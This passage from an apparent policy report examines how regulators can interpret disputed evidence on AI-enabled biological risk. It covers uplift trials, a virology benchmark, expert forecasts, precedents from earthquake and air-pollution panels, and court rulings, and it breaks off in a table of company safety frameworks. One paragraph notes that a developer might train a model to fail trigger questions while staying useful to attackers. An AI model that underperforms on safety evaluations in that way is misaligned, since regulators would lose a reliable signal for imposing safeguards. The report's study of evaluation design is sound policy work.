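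A worried expert can respond to any reassuring result by saying that testers might have found the capability if they had spent more. This objection is often fair, but it can be raised after every test, because testers could always spend more. A regulator needs to know how hard a real attacker would try and with what budget, and more tests of the model won't show that because it depends on the criminals.

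Testers also choose different comparison groups. The Virology Capabilities Test compares models with experts, the laboratory trial compares novices with other novices, and AISI compares each model with the one before. The AI Frontiers commentary criticizes some companies for setting their threshold for concern so high that a virologist would not meet it, even though a virologist's skills are enough to do serious harm.

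Choosing a baseline is getting harder as people who work without AI become a less relevant comparison. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the researchers gave everyone AI but varied the model. People using Claude Fable 5 to speed up a computer program needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This design works well for measuring the improvement from one model to the next. But if regulators relied on it alone, five successive models could each be 1.8 times as helpful as the last without anyone noticing that the total benefit had grown nineteenfold.

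Secrecy makes these disagreements harder to resolve. There are good reasons for it, since letting every critic try a dangerous model would defeat the purpose of restricting it, and detailed results in biology could help people who want to cause harm. But critics then have to trust testers who often have a stake in the answer. Anthropic benefits commercially if customers believe its model is the most capable, and AISLE does if they believe they don't need it. SecureBio, which carried out the notebook analysis with the research organisation RAND, also helped to create the Virology Capabilities Test and run the computer-based study, so it has long been committed to the view that the danger is serious.

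The laboratory trial received funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, and from Sentinel Bio. Each had a representative on the board that approved publication, though neither had authority over the design. This doesn't show that anyone distorted a result, but every side has interests at stake, so Goldman's test of who is more compromised doesn't help much here.

### Which remedies work?

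Pre-registration means publishing the main question and the method before seeing any results. It worked well in the laboratory trial, where Hong and colleagues named the core tasks as their main outcome beforehand and labelled the pooled analysis as a later addition. Without pre-registration, they could have led with the cell-growing result and announced that AI helps novices, or an opponent could have accused them of burying that result. Plans sometimes still have to change. After the study ended, the researchers cut the pass mark for producing the virus to a fifth of its original level, which had proved unrealistic. They did so before learning who had used AI, so they couldn't have been favouring either group.

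Independent adjudication protected against biased marking, but not against a badly chosen category. Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed them so that the judges couldn't tell which group each sample came from. But the judges could correctly apply the rule about requesting the right materials and still count someone who had also requested the wrong ones. Nobody noticed this until outsiders had access to the notebooks, which is a good argument for letting critics see the underlying records, under confidentiality if necessary.

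Neither study fixed in advance how much uplift would be too much, and setting that limit beforehand is probably the most useful change. Suppose a regulator passes any model that shows no statistically significant uplift. The mid-2025 models would pass, but so would almost any model in a trial of ten people, which gives companies a reason to run small trials. It is safer to pass a model only if the top of the interval around its estimated uplift is below a stated limit. In the laboratory trial the top was 2.62, so the models would pass if the limit were three times the internet group's success rate and fail if it were twice.

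The limit also determines how big the trial has to be. By a standard approximation, a trial needs about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, but only about 90 to detect a rise of 15 percentage points. Experts who can't agree on a limit can still work out, before paying for a trial, whether its result could change anyone's mind.

Time is a bigger obstacle to running a trial like this than money. One of its organisers, writing for METR (2026), puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark. But the trial took a team of four more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and its planned release.

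The organiser proposes running trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies apply to each model between trials. As the METR post acknowledges, this makes sense only if a company can tighten its safeguards later. It can't do that for a model whose weights anyone can download.

Outside reviews of companies' own risk reports could address some of what trials miss, if reviewers can publish their disagreements with the company and with one another. When Epoch AI reviewed whether Mythos was overhyped, a single verdict would have been useless. The review was valuable because it split the claim in two, accepting one part and leaving the other open, but it had only public evidence.

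A reviewer with access to the models could do more. But a company that grants access can also withdraw it, so the terms should guarantee, before the work starts, that the results will be published. For Mythos, the reviewer could give the old and new models the same budget, have them search the same unexamined code, and count the flaws that human experts confirm. Anthropic and its critics could agree beforehand on what margin would count as a leap.

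## Can experts agree in advance on what a test result would mean?

If Anthropic and its critics agreed on a margin beforehand, they could settle whether a model was a leap in finding software flaws, but they could still argue about how much danger the leap added. To avoid that argument, experts would have to make conditional forecasts before the test. If most of them say that a certain result would make an epidemic five times as likely, a regulator can make a rule that requires stronger safeguards after that result, even if the experts never agree on how likely an epidemic is today. *From capability uplift to capability governance* (Luhachack, Connell and Berger, 2026) describes a related "if–then" approach from the US National Academies, in which analysts watch for signs of new abilities.

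### Why the change may be easier to agree on

Suppose two experts calculate the risk of a deliberate epidemic by multiplying the number of people who could make a virus, the share of them who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attempt succeeds. One thinks one capable person in a million would try, and the other thinks one in 30 million. If they agree on everything else, their risk estimates differ by a factor of 30. But if both think a new model would make ten times as many people capable, both multiply their estimates by ten. Their disagreement about the share who would try doesn't affect this multiple, because each expert uses the same share before and after.

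The baseline risk cancels out only if AI affects all of it. Say two experts both put the risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year. One thinks all of it comes from attacks, so a model that makes attacks ten times as likely raises the risk to 3%. The other thinks 0.27% comes from laboratory accidents, which the model doesn't affect, and only 0.03% from attacks, so the same model raises the risk to 0.57%. The experts agree about today's risk and the model's effect on attacks, but their conditional forecasts differ by a factor of about five.

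### Forecasts tied to a virology test

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They also asked how 13 hypothetical findings about what AI can do would change that estimate. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME.

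The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The median rose to 1.5% when experts assumed that testers would find in early 2026 that AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Superforecasters gave similar answers.

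An expert who gives both figures must think AI is fairly unlikely to match the team. The 0.3% already allows for that possibility, so the probability of a match could be at most 0.3 ÷ 1.5, or 20%, even if there were no risk without one. That fits the participants' timelines, since most didn't expect AI to match the team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025. The institute thinks AI had probably also met another of the 13 conditions, by giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

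The institute's chart shows 95% intervals for the medians, not the range of the experts' answers. The experts disagreed widely on at least one underlying question. When the researchers asked whether a virus design capable of causing an epidemic already exists, the answers fell into two clusters, although some of the people who said it was almost certain seem to have misunderstood the question.

The experts were more hopeful about safeguards. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their leading models' weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), and if the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures would remove about nine tenths of the added risk.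 No company could put them all in place alone, because it can't keep its rivals' weights private or pass a law on DNA screening.

### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

Before the results of the laboratory trial came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what percentage of novices would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was 12% for novices with only the internet and 27% for those who also had AI. In the trial, 6.6% of the internet-only group and 5.2% of the AI group completed all three.

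Superforecasters came closest, with median forecasts of 8% success without AI and 16% with it. Virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%, and the biosecurity experts were in between. The groups were small, so these differences could be due to chance, though the order held in more than three quarters of the researchers' resampling runs. The superforecasters did better mostly because they knew how hard beginners find laboratory work. They were less accurate about the effect of AI. Their medians imply that it would double the success rate, while the virologists' imply an increase of only a third, which was also wrong but closer to the result.

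The same people estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter of them said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. Accuracy on the trial questions wasn't associated with any particular view of the danger. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best gave a median of 0.18%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%.

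Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, having seen the results and one another's forecasts. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 didn't change them and nine raised them. The range of answers also became much narrower. Some of this change may be people learning from the results, and some may be people moving towards the group. The survey can't separate the two because everybody saw both the results and the forecasts.

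Parry and colleagues also asked what the forecasters would think if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. These are the median answers:

| Novices with AI who complete the core tasks | Risk of an outbreak |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

This is a risk curve, and it rose for every group of forecasters. The curve doesn't fit very well with their other answers. Before they saw the results, they expected 27% of novices with AI to succeed, which corresponds to a risk of about 0.75% on the curve, yet their overall risk estimate was 0.3%. The two figures needn't match exactly, because the curve concerns a later trial and the medians come from different questions. But many of the forecasters had probably not connected their view of the trial with their view of the danger before they were asked to.

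The forecasters don't expect the higher results soon. After learning what happened in 2025, the median forecaster predicted 7% success with AI in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%, a remarkably narrow range given that the forecasters had just been wrong by a factor of five. Rodriguez and colleagues later found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held the novices back, which suggests the 2026 forecasts may be too low.

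### Two surprises in opposite directions

Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on the virology test and overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the test | After 2030 | By April 2025 |
| Novices with AI complete the core laboratory tasks | 27% | 5.2% |

A regulator who had adopted the test as a trigger would have demanded stronger safeguards in April 2025, on the grounds that the risk was now 1.5%, while one who had adopted the trial would have seen no reason to act. Both could have cited a panel of qualified people in support.

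The first panel's answers are a reason for caution about the test. The median expert thought that AI matching the virologists on it would raise the risk to 1.5%, slightly more than if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza (1.25%). The two figures are too close to rank, but it is odd that they are so close, since one is for answering written questions and the other is for people producing a virus. Perhaps the experts were also thinking of the help such a model could give to trained scientists. More likely, many of them assumed that a model that did this well on the test could get novices most of the way to making a virus, and the trial found little sign of that for the models of 2025.

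So the test tends to raise the alarm too early. Because trials are slow, a trigger based on the trial tends to raise it too late. The trial may also measure the wrong thing. One of its organisers points out in GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects.

The two measures work better in sequence. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends tests of this kind as cheap, repeatable and able to rule out capabilities. A model that can't answer questions about failed experiments is unlikely to be much help in coaching someone through laboratory work, so a low score is a decent reason not to pay for a trial. A high score could trigger a trial and temporary safeguards, and the trial's result could then decide whether the safeguards stay. The company would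 need to have the safeguards ready, which the organiser also recommends.

### From a risk curve to a threshold

Suppose a regulator decides that no AI model may add more than 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak. If each outbreak killed 100,000 people, that would be 200 expected deaths a year. On the forecasters' curve, the risk rises from 0.3% to 0.7% as the success rate goes from 5% to 25%, which is 0.02 points of risk for each point of success. If the line between them is straight, the risk reaches the regulator's limit of 0.5% at a success rate of

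5% + (0.5 − 0.3) ÷ 0.02 = 15%

The capability threshold is therefore reached if 15% of novices with AI complete the core tasks in a trial, compared with the roughly 5% who can do so with only the internet.

The trial will measure that rate imprecisely. Suppose that in a repeat trial of the same size, 12 of the 77 people with AI succeed. That is 15.6%, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 25%, and on the curve those rates correspond to risks from about 0.4% to 0.7%. A cautious regulator would want the top of the interval below 15%, which would allow at most five of the 77 to succeed. Four people succeeded with the mid-2025 models, so those models would have passed.

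The 15% also depends on using the median forecaster. The forecasters at the 25th and 75th percentiles began at 0.005% and 1%, and they would have very different thresholds even if they accepted the same proportional increases as the median forecaster. For the one who began at 1%, each extra percentage point of success adds about 0.067 percentage points of risk, so the model reaches the limit at a success rate of 8%. For the one who began at 0.005%, the model never reaches the limit, even if every novice succeeds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, says more generally that groups of human experts diverge enough to leave even the starting estimates uncertain.

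A relative rule would avoid this. If the regulator acted whenever a result doubled the risk, all three forecasters would put the threshold at 20% success. But the regulator would treat an extra 0.005 points of risk as seriously as an extra 1 point. The rule may be fine if the response is cheap, such as paying for a second trial, but it is a poor basis for blocking a release. People who think the risk is tiny can agree that it has doubled and still see no reason to give up the model's benefits.

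### The same link, built from six factors

A regulator can also work out the link between test and risk piece by piece, as Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, does for GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy. Righetti considers attacks by one to five people acting without a state or terrorist organisation, and counts an epidemic as more than 10,000 deaths:

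expected deaths per year = people with enough education and money × share who could make a virus in a laboratory × share who would get past the practical obstacles × share who would try that year × chance that an attack becomes an epidemic × deaths if it does

In the main scenario, AI meets two capability thresholds. A controlled trial finds that it raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months by 10 percentage points. In a separate study, judges from the national security field give the attack plans that graduates write with its help an average of 7 out of 9. Righetti then changes these inputs:

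| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would try, per million people per year | 0.3 (no change) | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Without safeguards, the chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% a year (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1% (0.15% to 13%), and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. US officials value a life at $8.75 million, so the extra 12,000 deaths come to about $100 billion. Righetti concludes that this would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The deaths do meet the definition, which starts at thousands, but $100 billion falls short of its "hundreds of billions".

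Most of the increase comes from assumptions that go beyond the trial result. Using Righetti's central values in the formula and changing only the graduates' success rate, from 1% to 11%, raises the risk to about 0.5%. The rest of the increase comes from assuming that the same AI would help the other two groups, and that people without a PhD would be twice as likely to try once it was easier. Without that doubling, the risk would reach about 0.7%, so nearly half of the increase depends on a guess about motives that no test of a model can check.

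The evidence on motives is very poor. Public records suggest about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States involving the poison ricin, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually intend to use it. Virologists have no special insight into motives, which supports Anterola and colleagues' view that panels on biological risk should include people who know about weapons programmes and defences as well as people who can interpret test scores.

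Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median risk went from 0.1% to 0.6%, close to Righetti's figures, but some of their 90% ranges for the same factor didn't overlap. They had read Righetti's draft before answering, which probably moved their estimates closer to Righetti's.

In both the survey by Williams and colleagues and the six-factor model, a major advance in AI's biological skills multiplies the estimated risk by five to seven. This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be, because Righetti helped write the survey and used its answers in the model, and the five superforecasters who reviewed the model had taken part in the survey. Unlike the survey, the model lets critics say which factor they reject.

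It also shows why a trigger has to include the starting success rate. In Righetti's scenario, graduates start at 1%, so a rise of 10 percentage points makes them 11 times as likely to succeed. In the laboratory trial, where the tasks were only part of the process, novices started at about 5%, so the same rise would only triple their rate.

### Will forecasters stand by what they said?

In July 2025, TIME ran the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The experts had said what they would think if AI matched the virologists, so the headline wasn't quite accurate. Most of them thought at the time that this was years away. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to ask them again, to see whether they had raised their estimates as they said they would.

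The survey on the laboratory trial offers a rough check on the earlier conditional forecast, which would suggest a risk of about 1.5% once o3 had matched the virologists. The survey took place after that result, and the median forecaster still put the risk at 0.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the second panel contained different people, with a larger proportion of superforecasters, and some of them may not have heard about o3's result or may have thought that new safeguards made up for it. But the second question covered a slightly broader set of disasters, which should have raised the estimate.

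Forecasters can sometimes lower a conditional forecast without being inconsistent. Suppose an expert thinks that a model that matches the virologists has a 50% chance of being a good laboratory coach. The expert puts the risk at 2.6% if it is and 0.4% if it isn't, which averages to 1.5%. If a trial shows that the model is a poor coach, the expert should lower the forecast to 0.4%. This can't explain the second panel's 0.3%, because its members gave that forecast before they knew the trial's results, while they still expected AI to more than double the novices' success rate.

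Almost anyone can find a reason to discount a test result afterwards, which is a problem for regulators. When a model passes a test much earlier than expected, for example, experts may conclude, perhaps correctly, that the test was easier than it looked. A regulator can limit such disputes by asking experts beforehand about combinations of results, such as how high the risk would be if a model passed the test and a trial then found no benefit. It can also write the rule so that safeguards apply from the day of the test result until a trial of a stated size shows that they are unnecessary. Experts can then change their minds without delaying the safeguards.

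The rule also gives developers a reason to keep scores down, because they have to tighten safeguards when a model matches the virologists. A developer might remove virology from the training data, which could make the model safer, or train the model to fail questions like those in the test, which could leave it just as useful to an attacker. The experts who said 1.5% were presumably thinking of models that hadn't been trained to avoid the trigger.

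Using several measures makes this harder, and Righetti recommends combining tests, red-teaming and other evidence. Testers can also keep their questions secret and replace them regularly. But the experts made their forecast about a particular test, so they need to make a new forecast if the new questions are easier or harder than the old ones.

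## How have regulators in other fields acted on divided expertise?

When experts disagree, a regulator who ties a rule to their forecasts has to choose between them, and the losing side may challenge the choice in court. Regulators of nuclear plants, air pollution and food have faced this problem for decades. The best-documented case is a dispute over earthquakes, in which two large studies of the same American nuclear plants gave very different results.

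### Two studies of the same power plants

Large earthquakes are rare in the United States east of the Rocky Mountains, so records alone can't show how often one will badly shake a nuclear plant there. In 1982 the US Geological Survey suggested that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assess the likelihood of large earthquakes along the eastern seaboard. The NRC paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to estimate the yearly probability that shaking would exceed a given strength at all 69 sites with operating plants. The NRC also recommended that the industry do an independent study, and a group of utilities paid the Electric Power Research Institute to study 56 of the sites.

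The two studies used experts differently, as Sobel describes in *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (1994). Livermore questioned 11 experts individually about where and how often earthquakes happen, and five others about how strongly the ground shakes at a given distance. EPRI put its earthquake experts into six teams and had its own analysts choose and weight the ground-shaking models.

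*Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the Livermore and EPRI studies' mean estimates differed significantly at most sites, while their medians were much closer. A few very high answers can raise a mean sharply, and one person gave some of those in the Livermore study. The Department of Energy's *Summary of LLNL/EPRI Ratio for Peak Ground Acceleration* (1992) compares the two studies' median estimates for shaking at a fifth of the acceleration of gravity. At the typical site, Livermore's figure was 1.67 times EPRI's, or 1.06 times with Livermore's fifth ground-shaking expert left out.

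The Department of Energy also had nuclear sites of its own to protect, and one of its working groups had to decide whether to use Livermore's study or EPRI's. *Seismic Working Group Meeting of March 11, 1991* (1992) records the group's conclusion that neither study's mean was fit to use directly. Livermore's mean was generally above the 85th percentile of its own range of estimates, and the group doubted that the highest estimates were realistic. The group also noted a suggestion that some of EPRI's teams had underestimated how often earthquakes happen, so both studies may have had errors.

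As a stopgap, the Department of Energy's *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992) recommended using the medians from both studies without the fifth expert, and applying a correction factor of 1.65 or 1.8 to approximate the mean. By then the fifth expert had changed the disputed model, and Livermore's preliminary new results for one site fitted better when that expert's old answers were left out. Excluding the expert still set a risky precedent, because dropping the expert responsible for a gap will usually close it.

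### A mistake in how Livermore asked the question

Much of the remaining gap came from how Livermore had asked its experts about uncertainty. Seismologists describe how often earthquakes happen in a region with the formula

log₁₀ N = a − b × m

where N is the number of earthquakes a year of at least magnitude m. The value of a sets the overall number of earthquakes, and b sets how quickly they become rarer as they get larger. In the 1980s, Livermore asked each expert for a and b, and for the uncertainty in each.

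Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an expert's best estimates are a = 3 and b = 0.9, which imply an earthquake of magnitude 4 or more about once in four years and one of magnitude 7 or more about once in 2,000 years. The expert thinks that a could be as high as 3.5 and b as low as 0.75. If a computer picks those two values together, magnitude 7 earthquakes come once in 56 years. But those values also imply about three earthquakes of magnitude 4 every year, which seismographs would have recorded. A high value of a is believable only with a high value of b. If a is 3.5, b must be about 1.03 to fit the record of small earthquakes, and magnitude 7 earthquakes then come less than once in 4,000 years.

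Livermore questioned its experts again in 1992 and 1993, interviewing them in person and showing them what their earlier answers implied alongside the historical record. Instead of asking for a and b, it asked how often earthquakes happen at two particular magnitudes. Sobel reports that the experts' preferred earthquake rates hardly changed, but their uncertainty shrank substantially. The new rate estimates and new estimates of ground shaking together cut the mean hazard by a factor of 5 to 30 for the same level of shaking, with the rate estimates alone accounting for a factor of about five.

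So the mean hazard had been several times too high for a reason that had little to do with the experts' beliefs about earthquakes. More discussion of geology between the Livermore and EPRI experts would probably not have revealed this. The second study helped because the gap between the two results gave people a reason to look for mistakes.

### Aiming for a fair picture of the disagreement

In 1993 the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, seven specialists led by the risk analyst Robert Budnitz. Some of those involved wanted it to settle the differences between the two studies, but the committee concluded that the main difficulties were procedural rather than scientific and chose to write guidance for future studies instead.

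Budnitz and colleagues list several meanings of "consensus". Experts might agree on a single value, or on the same probability distribution for it. Failing that, they might agree that some distribution fairly represents the panel's views, or those of the whole informed scientific community. The committee aimed for this last kind of agreement, because experts who disagree about ground shaking can often agree about what their colleagues think. In its trial workshops, experts disagreed about which model of ground shaking they would use if they could use only one, but they gave very similar weights when asked to spread them across all the models.

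The guidance therefore changes the role of experts on a panel. They must act as evaluators, who listen to and question proponents (scientists who each argue for one theory) and judge how credible each theory is. Each evaluator gives a personal assessment, then estimates what the wider community would conclude if it had seen the same data and heard the same debates. A small team called the integrator combines the assessments and takes responsibility for the result. The committee had found that in earlier studies nobody clearly held that responsibility, and that some experts saw the method of combining their answers as a "black box".

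The integrator can give experts unequal weights, which the committee thought necessary in rare cases. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998), in *Use of Technical Expert Panels*, recall an expert who was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the Mercalli scale (total destruction) would strike throughout a region of the country. Equal weighting on a panel of five would give that opinion a weight of one in five. But if even the expert agrees that no more than one seismologist in a hundred would share the opinion, the integrator can reasonably reduce its weight to one in a hundred.

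Reducing an outlying expert's weight may not be enough. Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of severe shaking at 1 in 100,000, and a fifth puts it at 1 in 100. With equal weights, the mean is about 1 in 500. If the fifth expert's weight is cut to 1%, the mean is about 1 in 9,000, which is still 11 times the other four experts' estimate. The regulator still has to judge whether the fifth expert's reasons are good.

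Treating the opinion of a scientific community as the thing to measure is also risky, since a lone dissenter may be right. The committee guarded against this by defining an outlier as an expert whose position is both far from the others' and unsupported by solid data or reasoning. In 2012 the NRC went further and restated the aim as capturing the range of technically defensible interpretations, which puts more emphasis on what the evidence can support and less on how many people believe it.

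### Four levels of study

A full panel is expensive, so the committee described four levels of study, all with the same aim.

| Level | What the integrator does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reviews the published research and weighs the competing models |
| 2 | Also contacts the people who developed the models or know the site |
| 3 | Brings these people together to defend their views and challenge one another's |
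| 4 | Runs a panel of evaluators and combines their assessments |

The choice of level depends on how contentious a question is, how much it affects the result, and how much time and money are available. One study can use different levels for different questions. In an example from Budnitz and colleagues, engineers assessing a large bridge in Illinois use a Level 3 study to estimate how often very large earthquakes struck the area in the distant past, and a Level 1 review for everything else.

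American regulators still use this system. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules require the uncertainty in a plant's design earthquake to be addressed "through an appropriate analysis", and the NRC published the committee's guidance in response. It issued an updated version in 2018, and its staff took part in a Level 2 study in 2021 on how the soil and rock at a site affect shaking. The former rivals also stopped producing separate answers. In 2012 EPRI, the Department of Energy and the NRC released a joint model of earthquake sources after a four-year Level 3 study. According to PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants*, it replaced the models that industry and government had used since the late 1980s, and the NRC asked plants to re-evaluate their hazards with it.

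That is good evidence that the procedure can produce a result both sides will use, but much weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate, because nobody can check a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year against a few decades of records. The estimates could also meet the committee's stated goal of staying stable for five to ten years, unless important new information appeared, and still be wrong.

### Twelve experts on fine particles

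The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) dealt with a similar problem by showing the public how far its experts disagreed. Fine particles, from sources such as power stations and vehicle exhausts, are small enough to get deep into the lungs. By the mid-2000s, large studies had linked long-term exposure to early death, but scientists disagreed about how strong the effect was and whether the particles themselves were the cause. The disagreement mattered because avoided deaths made up as much as 90% of the benefits the agency calculated for its air rules.

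In 2006 a contractor for the agency interviewed 12 leading experts individually. Each gave a probability distribution for how far deaths would fall if particle levels fell slightly. Ten thought it at least 90% likely that the particles cause early deaths. The other two put the probability at 70% and 35%.

The agency used these answers in its cost-benefit analysis of a tighter national standard that year. It ran the calculation separately for each expert, labelled A to L, instead of merging their answers into a single estimate, and printed the results next to estimates taken directly from the health studies. The estimated number of deaths avoided each year ranged from about 1,200 for the least worried expert to about 13,000 for the most worried. The yearly benefits ranged from roughly $9 billion to $75 billion, compared with costs of about $5.4 billion.

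This is close to what Morgan and Keith recommend. The experts' estimates differed by a factor of about ten, but the benefits exceeded the costs under every estimate, so the agency didn't have to decide which expert was right.

But the analysis didn't determine the standard. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that the agency may not consider costs when it sets national air-quality standards. The agency tightened the daily limit on fine particles but kept the annual limit at 15 micrograms per cubic metre, although its scientific advisers had recommended 13 or 14. In 2009 a federal appeals court sent the annual limit back to the agency, which hadn't adequately explained why 15 was strict enough to protect health.

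### What courts allow

American courts generally let an agency choose between qualified experts if it can explain its choice. The leading case is *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council*, decided by the Supreme Court in 1989. The Army Corps of Engineers was building a dam in Oregon when new documents suggested that it would harm fish more than the Corps had predicted. The Corps had the new evidence reviewed, disagreed with it, and declined to write another environmental study. The Court unanimously upheld this decision. It held that when specialists disagree, an agency may rely on "the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts", even if the judges would have found the other side more convincing. But the agency must have looked carefully at the evidence against its position.

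*Marsh* would protect an agency that acted on the more worrying view as much as it protected the Corps, which acted on the more reassuring one.

In 1998 the appeals body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) accepted that a responsible government may act in good faith on a divergent scientific opinion from "qualified and respected sources". The case concerned the European Community's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, which the United States and Canada had challenged. Governments often quote this principle, but the Europeans lost the case. Most of their evidence concerned the dangers of the hormones in general, while the treaty required an assessment of the risk from residues in meat. One scientist, George Lucier, estimated that risk at about one extra case of breast cancer for every million women. The appeals body decided that this single opinion wasn't enough, because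 it didn't come from studies Lucier had carried out on residues in meat.

The European Union's own courts were more receptive to precaution in 2002, in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*. The EU had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic fed to farm animals to speed their growth, because bacteria in the animals might become resistant and pass the resistance on to people. Its scientific committee had advised that the evidence didn't justify a ban, but the court upheld it. The court ruled that authorities may take precautions before a risk is proved to be real or serious, but they need a scientific assessment first and can't act on a purely hypothetical risk. If they reject their own committee's advice, they must give reasons of at least the same scientific standard. The EU had done so in this case, partly by drawing on the committee's own analysis.

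Recent US rulings have reduced judges' deference to agencies much more on what laws mean than on technical judgement. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what an ambiguous law means instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading, but it left in place the more deferential review of agencies' factual findings. The same week, in *Ohio v. EPA*, the court suspended an air-pollution plan because the agency had probably failed to explain whether its emission limits still made sense if some states dropped out. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a Utah railway, the court again told judges to defer to agencies' scientific and predictive judgements in environmental reviews.

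Suppose Congress passed a law against AI models that pose a "foreseeable and material risk" of catastrophe, the phrase in California's law. A court would decide for itself what "material" means. If it decided that a one in 1,000 chance was material, an agency could probably still rely on its own experts' estimate that a particular model exceeded that figure, provided it had seriously addressed the view of experts who put the risk at one in a million.

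### How much of this applies to AI?

Budnitz and colleagues thought their procedure would work equally well for volcanoes, floods, nuclear safety and climate change. AI is harder than any of these in at least one important way, because nobody has a formula for estimating the probability of a catastrophe from the number of minor incidents. Seismologists have about 300 years of historical records for the eastern United States, and a formula relating small earthquakes to large ones lets them learn from minor tremors. The experts on fine particles could draw on studies that had followed hundreds of thousands of people for years.

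Speed is another difficulty. The ground beneath a power plant changed very little during the four years the joint earthquake study took, but leading AI companies release new models every few months. A regulator could partly address this by using different levels for different questions, as in the bridge example. A full panel could estimate every few years how many people want to carry out a biological attack and how hard it is to get the materials, since both probably change slowly. A smaller team could then update the estimate of how much the newest model adds to the risk.

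The integrator would also struggle to say who belongs to the informed community. A seismologist can be identified as a one-in-a-hundred outlier because people roughly agree on who the hundred are. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% might be an outlier among economists but ordinary among AI safety researchers. Most such people can also give detailed reasons for their estimates, so they wouldn't meet the committee's definition of an outlier. The later aim of representing every technically defensible view avoids the need to count experts, but it works only if people can agree on which views are defensible, and that may be what they disagree about in a dispute over whether AI's makers will be able to control it.

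The NRC also had powers that few AI regulators have. It could require plant owners to re-evaluate their hazards, and its own staff could check the work. The industry and the government both had access to earthquake records, so they could study the same sites independently. Two independent studies of an AI model would be just as useful for exposing mistakes, but the company would have to give both teams access to the model and its test records.

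The lesson from Livermore's mistake is the easiest to apply to AI. An organiser who asks separately for the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes and the damage per attack can easily get combinations that no expert believes. To check for this, the organiser can work out what each expert's high and low values imply for a figure already on record, such as last year's ransomware losses, and show the expert the result. This takes an afternoon and doesn't require experts to agree about the future of AI. The check works much less well for biological attacks, because there are hardly any past losses to compare with.

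The court rulings apply less directly to AI, because the WTO case was decided under a treaty about food safety and animal and plant health, and *Marsh* protects only agencies that already have the legal power to act. *Pfizer* is the closest to a usable precedent, at least in Europe. A regulator who restricted a model because it had helped novices make a virus in a controlled trial would have the kind of assessment the court asked for. The objection that the risk was hypothetical would be stronger if the regulator acted only because more advanced systems might someday escape human control, even if many respected experts shared that worry.

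## What do AI companies and governments do now when the evidence is disputed?

The company that builds an AI model usually decides whether it is too dangerous to release. The leading companies publish frameworks that list their capability thresholds and what they will do when a model reaches one. The latest versions are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

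### What each company has to show

| Company | Threshold | What the company should show | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known chemical or biological weapon | A "strong argument" that users and thieves won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | The chief executive and a designated safety officer |
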